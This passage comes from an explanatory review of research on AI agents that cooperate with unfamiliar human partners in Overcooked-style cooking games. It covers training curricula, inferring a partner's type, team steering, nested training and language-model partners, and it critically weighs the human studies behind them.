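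In *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, You, Ha and colleagues (2025) had more success by choosing combinations of partner and kitchen carefully. The agent trains with frozen earlier versions of itself, and each of these partners has a list of the kitchens where the agent scored worst with it. Training favours the partner with the lowest score on its list, then the hardest kitchens on that list. Before using a kitchen, the program checks that the cooks can reach every object, because an impossible kitchen would always seem to need the most practice. When paired with a human proxy in five unfamiliar kitchens, the agent outscored agents trained by three other methods, including self-play in random kitchens.

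Zhang and colleagues combined CEC with fictitious co-play in a method they call cross-environment co-play (CECP). They first train several agents by CEC and save an early, a middle and a late version of each. Six of these agents supply 18 frozen partners. A new agent then trains with a random partner in a random kitchen:

π* = argmax E[J_m(π, ρ)], with both the kitchen m and the partner ρ drawn at random

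The new agent also has to predict the next state of the game. Its network summarises its observations so far in the episode, and a second part of the network makes the prediction from this summary and the agent's own action. If the partner is standing at a pot with an onion, the network can't predict how many onions the pot will hold at the next timestep without predicting whether the partner will drop this one in. The summary therefore has to contain information about the partner as well as the kitchen, and the agent chooses its actions from the same summary. When Zhang and colleagues removed the prediction task, cross-play scores clearly fell.

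### Private conventions in a foraging game

Zhang and colleagues first tested CECP in a foraging game on a grid with two goals. The players earn a reward only if both reach the same goal and stay there. The goals move between episodes, and the researchers reserved some positions for testing.

Self-play and fictitious co-play agents trained on a single arrangement failed when the goals moved. CEC agents handled new positions well with their training partner, but their scores dropped with a new partner. When both the partner and the positions were new, CEC scored about half as much as CECP.

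A convention could survive here even when the goals move. One pair of agents might always meet at the goal farther to the left, and another at the goal nearer the top. Each rule works wherever the goals are, so moving them gives neither pair a reason to change. But if the positions are random, agents from different pairs would go to different goals about half the time. Zhang and colleagues don't report which rules their agents used, but they conclude that varied environments alone didn't prevent conventions in this game.

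The CEC-trained partners had conventions in the kitchens too. In Coordination Ring, when holding an onion in the bottom left corner, some preferred to set off clockwise and others counterclockwise. Self-play agents and people had clashed over the same choice in 2019.

The layout suggests why training in other kitchens didn't settle which way agents should walk around the loop, which has eight squares. If a pot is one step from the onions, a cook who turns back after each delivery walks two steps per round trip, while one who always goes clockwise walks eight. In such kitchens, an agent does better by taking the shorter way. In the original Coordination Ring, however, the pots are four steps from the onions in both directions, so each agent needs some other rule for choosing a direction.

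### CECP with agents and people

In Overcooked, Zhang and colleagues compared CECP with CEC and with methods trained separately in each of the five original kitchens. CECP, which hadn't trained in those kitchens, had the highest average score both in cross-play and with a human proxy. In 100 other, generated kitchens, the single-kitchen methods failed, and CECP again outscored CEC. The researchers published these scores only as charts.

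They then recruited 73 people and assigned each to either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Everyone played one 200-timestep episode with an agent from each of six methods, in random order. CECP scored significantly higher than the other five, which included CEC, fictitious co-play, MEP and CoMeDi. Participants also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating, and said it got in their way less.

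This is good evidence that training with varied partners helps beyond training in varied kitchens, although the prediction task may account for part of the advantage over CEC. It doesn't establish that CECP is the best available partner for people, because the study left out E3T, which had outscored CEC with people a year earlier, and state blocking, which outscored E3T in a separate study.

Neither the CEC study nor the CECP study had people play Asymmetric Advantages, so we don't know whether either method prevents the two-pot stall with a human partner, and we can't tell from cross-play scores.

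### Wider experience or general norms?

Jha and colleagues attribute CEC's success to general norms of cooperation, such as dividing up roles and avoiding collisions. A simpler explanation is that agents trained in many kitchens have encountered more states and are therefore less likely to fail in unfamiliar ones.

Some of the evidence fits the simpler explanation well. In Counter Circuit, Jha and colleagues mapped how often agents visited each square. One self-play agent took a clockwise route and another a counterclockwise one. Each seemed to use at most one pot, and they struggled to work together. A CEC agent spread its visits more evenly, spent most time near the pots, dispensers and serving point, and could work with both. State augmentation, which starts self-play episodes from other pairs' states, also improved cross-play without changing the kitchen.

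The low collision rate with people is consistent with a norm, but also with wider experience. CEC starts the cooks in random positions, so two copies of the agent often have to get out of each other's way. An agent could learn to step aside through this practice alone.

If training in many kitchens led agents to the same protocols, separately trained agents should act more alike. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently partners act in groups of eight. A score of 0 means all eight choose each action with the same probability, and higher scores mean more disagreement.

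| Kitchen | Partners trained in many kitchens | Partners trained in this kitchen only |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0.387 | 0.242 |
| Coordination Ring | 0.245 | 0.384 |
| Counter Circuit | 0.334 | 0.377 |
| Cramped Room | 0.222 | 0.261 |
| Forced Coordination | 0.308 | 0.281 |
| Average | 0.299 | 0.309 |

(The right-hand column is for the partners used in fictitious co-play.)

Agents trained in many kitchens disagreed less in Coordination Ring, as the norms account predicts, but on average they disagreed almost as much as the others. In Asymmetric Advantages they disagreed more. That would make sense if training only in that kitchen leads every agent to the top pot, though Zhang and colleagues don't report which pots the partners used.

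The measure is rough. Each group was scored in the states its own members reached, and some disagreements are harmless, since two cooks can prefer different pots and still work well together. Agents could also share a norm, such as giving way, while taking different routes. Even so, these scores, the foraging game results and the drop with two pairs of goals all count against the stronger hope from 2019 that varied kitchens would force agents to learn the protocols people use.

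A direct test would compare two self-play agents that had seen an equally wide range of states in Asymmetric Advantages. One would train only in that kitchen, from many different starting states, and the other would also train in many other kitchens. If the second agent played better with people, wider experience of Asymmetric Advantages couldn't be the whole explanation.

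## Adapting to the partner during play

An agent can cope with unfamiliar partners by using either a robust policy, which plays much the same way with everyone and does reasonably well with most, or an adaptive policy, which changes its behaviour as it learns what kind of partner it has.

In the two-pot kitchen, a robust agent might load whichever pot has room and serve any finished soup when its partner is busy with an onion. An adaptive agent might start by loading only the top pot, then change its routine once its partner's behaviour shows that this won't work.

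A robust policy can choose its action from the current state alone, but an adaptive one also needs a record of what its partner has done. We can tell them apart by putting an agent in the same state after two different histories and checking whether it acts differently. Carroll and colleagues' human-trained agent would fail this test even though it used both pots. Its network had no memory, so it responded to what was in the pots without learning anything about the person during play.

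Memory alone doesn't make an agent adaptive. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) point out in *NestRL* that an agent trained with varied partners may still learn one routine that works tolerably with all of them, or even ignore its partner.

### Which pot does this partner use?

Suppose an agent has met two types of partner. One uses only the top pot, and the other uses both. Before the game, the agent gives the second type a probability of 0.10. When a partner drops in an onion, the chance that it goes into the bottom pot is 0.02 for the first type and 0.5 for the second. All these numbers are invented. After one onion in the bottom pot, Bayes' rule gives

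P(uses both pots) = (0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.02) ≈ 0.74

| Onions the partner has added | Belief that the partner uses both pots |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| One in the bottom pot | 0.74 |
| Two in the bottom pot | 0.99 |
| Three in the top pot | 0.01 |
| Three in the top pot, then one in the bottom pot | 0.27 |

The agent's belief about its partner's type changes quickly when the partner puts an onion in the bottom pot, because the second type is 25 times as likely as the first to do this. An onion in the top pot is weaker evidence, since both types often put onions there.

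This belief helps only if the agent has also learned something else to do. Suppose it knows two routines, with these invented scores:

| Agent's routine | Partner uses only the top pot | Partner uses both pots |
|---|---|---|
| Load the top pot and wait | 260 | 90 |
| Use either pot, and serve when needed | 200 | 180 |

If b is the probability that the partner uses both pots, the first routine earns 260 − 170b on average and the second earns 200 − 20b. The agent should therefore switch to the second routine once b exceeds 0.4, and a single onion in the bottom pot is enough to raise b above that threshold. In the earlier reconstruction of the stall, that onion arrives at timestep 6, so the agent would have no reason to keep waiting after that.

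A self-play agent that has never practised the second routine could identify its partner's type correctly and still stand at the top pot. It could also fail to identify the type. If every partner in training used only the top pot, the agent may give the other type a probability of zero, which will stay at zero however many onions the partner puts in the other pot.

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues proposed an agent that would learn several models of people, work out during play which one best fitted its partner, and use that model to plan its actions.

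### Finding types of partner in recorded games

*TALENTS* is a method of this kind, introduced in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025). Instead of defining the types by hand, the researchers find them in recordings of trained agents:

1. Record 500 to 700 games between agents from a partner population.
2. Train a neural network to compress 50 timesteps of a player's behaviour into eight numbers, and to predict the player's next 50 actions from those numbers and the current view of the kitchen.
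3. Sort these lists of numbers into groups of similar behaviour. A measure of how clearly the groups separate determines how many to use, which was 11 in one kitchen.
4. Train a new agent with partners generated from each group, and tell it which group its partner comes from.

The group label raises or lowers the agent's preference for each action, so the agent can learn a different response to each group. With a new partner, it has no label and has to infer the group. It gives each of the K groups a weight, starting with equal weights. If group c predicted the partner's latest action a with probability p_c(a), the update has two steps:

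w̃_c = w_c · p_c(a)^η, rescaled so that the weights add up to one

new w_c = (1 − α) · w̃_c + α/K

The agent then plays its response to the group with the highest weight. With η = 1 and α = 0, the weights follow the same Bayesian update as in the two-pot example. The researchers set η to 0.2, so that each action changes the weights less, and α to 0.4.

The second step, called fixed share, matters when a partner changes strategy. Without it, three onions in the top pot of the two-pot example lower the belief in the other type so much that one onion in the bottom pot raises it only to 0.27. If the agent redistributes a tenth of the total weight equally among the types after every onion, the same four onions leave the belief at 0.71. The drawback is that the agent can never become completely sure of its partner's type.

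The researchers justify this rule with a quantity called tracking regret. Each prediction has a loss, −log p_c(a), which is large when the partner does something the group made unlikely. Tracking regret is the agent's total loss minus the lowest total it could have had by choosing the best groups in hindsight, with at most m − 1 changes of group. With a well-chosen α, fixed share keeps this regret over T timesteps to the order of

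√(T · m · ln(KT/m))

This grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per timestep shrinks as the game goes on. But the guarantee covers only predictions of the partner's actions, not how well the pair makes soup together. A group may predict a person's actions well even if the agent's response to that group works badly with that person.

The researchers tested the sharing step by replacing the agent's partner halfway through a game. A version without sharing failed to update its belief and earned less in the second half.

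TALENTS had the highest average score in three of four kitchens when tested with 12 unfamiliar simulated partners. In Forced Coordination, a simpler agent, trained with the same population for the best average score, scored higher. The researchers suggest that TALENTS received too little reward to learn from in that kitchen because many of its practice partners were ineffective.

They then recruited 119 people, who each played three four-minute games in one of three kitchens. Their partners were TALENTS, GAMMA (which also trains with generated partners) and the simpler agent, in random order. The game was more complicated than the original, with two recipes and time limits on orders. The researchers slowed the agents to a human pace. TALENTS scored significantly higher than both other agents (p < .05). People also rated it higher than the simpler agent for fluency and trust.

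The researchers excluded inactive players and people who failed attention checks. The degrees of freedom in their tests suggest that about 86 people remained in the score comparison and 64 in the ratings. The study supports TALENTS as a whole, but it doesn't show how much adaptation during play contributed, because nobody played with a version with it switched off.

### Steering the team towards better play

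In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) want the agent to recognise how the team works and also improve it. Their method, influence-based team steering, starts by training five different teams.

During this training, an agent earns a bonus when its action makes a teammate more likely to do something useful within the next four timesteps. For example, if putting an onion on the counter raises that chance from 0.2 to 0.5, the bonus is proportional to 0.3. Another bonus rewards teams for playing differently from one another.

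A second network then learns to tell from the last 20 timesteps which of the five teams the current play resembles. If p(m) is the probability it gives to team m, and S(m) is that team's score on a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated quality of the current play is

Q = Σ p(m) · S(m)

Suppose there are just two teams, one with a quality of 1 and the other 0.4. If the probability of the better team rises from 0.3 to 0.6, Q rises from 0.58 to 0.76. Sheng and Paleja train the final agent with rewards for soup and for increases in Q over the next ten timesteps. The reward is not used in games with people, but the agent still receives the second network's summary of recent play and can respond to it.

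Sheng and Paleja recruited 30 people. Ten played with one agent each, and the other 20 formed ten pairs that each played with an agent as a third cook. All of them played in versions of Forced Coordination, Asymmetric Advantages and Pipeline, a kitchen where onions pass through a longer chain of steps before reaching a pot. The steering agent did significantly better than the two alternatives, MEP and GAMMA, in two of the six settings:

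| Setting | Steering | MEP | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, one person and one agent | 251.4 | 217.0 | 173.7 |
| Forced Coordination, two people and one agent | 479.1 | 435.1 | 423.0 |

In Pipeline, the corrected p-value for the steering agent's advantage over GAMMA was .0039, the smallest that a two-sided test of this kind can give with ten participants. If the test was two-sided, all ten scored higher with the steering agent.

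Asymmetric Advantages showed no significant difference with either team size. This doesn't rule out a benefit, because ten participants or teams per setting are too few to detect a small one. The result is also weak evidence about the two-pot stall, because the game removed the difference in speed between people and agents by waiting until every player had chosen an action, and Sheng and Paleja don't report which pots the players used. In simulated two-player games in this kitchen, self-play scored slightly higher than steering (801 against 776). Sheng and Paleja suggest that steering helps most when rewards are hard to find, whereas in this kitchen the onions are close to the pot.

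### People adapt to the agent

People also adapt to the agents they play with. In Cramped Room, for example, they learned to keep clear of the self-play agents' fixed delivery route, which can raise the score even if the agent hasn't improved.

The score can also fail to reflect extra work the person does. Suppose someone takes four extra steps to let the agent pass while a soup is cooking. If they still reach the pot before the soup is ready, the score is the same as if the agent had given way, even though the person walked further and had to plan around the agent.

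In a small experiment reported in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026), people played 20 episodes of Cramped Room with the same self-play agent, whose policy never changed. Among the 23 people analysed, the team's score didn't change significantly over the episodes, but people made a growing share of the deliveries. Pairs of people improved steadily.

McDonald and Gonzalez think people's learning had little visible effect on the score because the agent could do most of the task alone. The experiment does show that the division of work can change while the score stays flat. It doesn't show that people ended up working harder, because someone who takes over the deliveries may carry fewer onions. It was also a demonstration of their software rather than a definitive study.

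Questionnaires can measure some of what scores don't. For example, participants said that CECP got in their way less than other agents did. Sheng and Paleja asked people whether they often had to adjust their actions to account for their AI teammates, which comes close to measuring this hidden work directly, but they published only averages over broader categories. In their three-player games, people trusted their human teammates more than any of the agents.

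### Training for a partner who also adapts

If both players adapt, they can keep getting in each other's way, like two people in a corridor who step aside in the same direction. An agent might give up on the top pot and move to the bottom one just as its partner moves from the bottom pot to the top one. Training with partners that don't adapt doesn't prepare an agent for this.

Biswas and colleagues studied the problem in a kitchen with three possible salads. Each salad needs one ingredient from each player, and the players can't discuss which to make. Their method, NestRL, trains agents in stages:

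1. Write simple partners that each always make the same salad.
2. Train a group of agents with these fixed partners, so that they learn to follow whichever salad their partner chooses.
3. Freeze those agents and train the final agent with them.

The second-stage agents usually waited to see what their partner would do, so the final agent learned to take the lead. It committed to a salad before its partner did in about 80% of episodes.

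Biswas and colleagues compared ordinary and nested training across six network designs. With unfamiliar partners who adapted, agents given ordinary training succeeded in 35% to 63% of episodes, depending on the design. Nested training raised this to between 68% and 92%, so the improvement didn't depend on one particular network.

Twenty-five people then played two rounds of five episodes with NestRL and two such rounds with PACE, an existing method that learns to identify its partner. The pair delivered a salad in 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE (p = .024). People rated NestRL as more adaptive (4.42, against 2.56 for PACE) and felt less time pressure with it.

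Success with NestRL also rose over the five episodes of a round, while success with PACE stayed flat. Biswas and colleagues attribute the rise to the agent adapting to the person, but people learning to follow an agent that usually chooses first could also explain it. A fixed agent that always starts the same salad would be a useful control. If people improved just as much with that agent, their own learning could explain the trend.

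A predictable agent can therefore still be a good partner. If all three salads are equally good, a person loses little by following the agent's choice. But in the two-pot kitchen, a person who follows an agent that uses only one pot gives up the soup the second pot could have made.

### Language models as first-time partners

A large language model could avoid some of the problems of self-play because it doesn't learn the game by playing with copies of itself. It can read the rules and use general knowledge about kitchens and teamwork. But it also has to act in time. The game used to test TALENTS runs at ten timesteps per second, so a model that took two seconds to choose an action would miss 20 timesteps, which is how long a soup takes to cook in the original game.

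Sheng and Paleja used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to play the part of unfamiliar partners. They gave it the rules and one of three personalities (agreeable, extraverted or neurotic), and it chose one of the six basic actions at each timestep. The average scores of the trained agents with these partners were:

| Trained agent | Average score with GPT-5-mini partners |
|---|---|
| Steering | 186.9 |
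| GAMMA | 158.6 |
| MEP | 133.7 |
| Fictitious co-play | 110.6 |

These scores compare the trained agents. They don't compare language models with other kinds of partner, or show that a model told to be anxious or agreeable plays like a person with that personality.

Other experiments test the language model itself, but often with artificial partners. Biswas and colleagues paired a language-model agent with trained adaptive agents in their salad kitchen. In *Collab-Overcooked* (2025), the teammate is another language model. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the five standard kitchens and compares its method with trained agents, a human proxy and two other language-model methods.

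*DPMT* (2025) describes a language-model agent designed to play with a person in real time. It chooses from 21 high-level actions, such as cooking a particular soup, so one decision can cover many timesteps. This helps it keep up with the game, but it also gives the agent ready-made skills that a self-play agent has to learn.

No sound test from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare language models with trained agents as first-time partners for people in the standard kitchens. Such a test would have the same people play with both kinds of partner, at normal speed and in random order. It would record the score, how long each player waited and how often each gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, it would also record which pots each player used, to check whether a language model detects that its partner is filling the other pot.
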